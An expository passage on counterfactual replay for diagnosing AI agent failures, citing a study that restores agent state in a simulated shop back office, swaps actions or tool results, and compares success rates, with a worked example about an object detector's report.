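To show that a result caused an answer, an investigator has to rerun the agent from the moment of the call with a different result. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop in which this kind of replay is possible. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action, and let the same agent continue five times. They also run five replays in which the agent's original action stays in place. The effect of the change is

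success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

An agent may behave differently on a second try even if nothing has changed, and without the second term an investigator could mistake that difference for the effect of an edit. Canale and Soulis set aside 40 of 143 recorded runs because the outcome was not stable enough when the agent repeated its own action. They also note that a change that repairs a run may not reveal what caused the failure, since a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake.

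Their study replaced actions, but the same procedure works for results. The log would have to contain the full prompt, including the order and descriptions of the tools, the model's exact version and settings, the arguments before and after the software changed them, and the result as the model received it. It would also need a copy of the environment, because websites change and nobody can repeat a real refund to see what the agent does next.

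Suppose an agent answered that a picture shows two armchairs after a detector reported two. An investigator replays the turn ten times with the original report, ten times with "no information" in its place, and ten times with a report of three. If the agent says "two" in all ten replays with the original report, nine with "no information" and none with the report of three, it would probably have given the same answer without the detector, but it would have followed a different report. If it says "two" in nearly all thirty, the report had little or no effect on the answer, yet the original log is the same in both cases.

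Replays of this kind don't explain why the agent called the detector. To find out, the investigator has to rerun the agent from a point before the call, changing the wording of the question, the tool's description or the formatting template one at a time, and see whether the agent still calls the detector.
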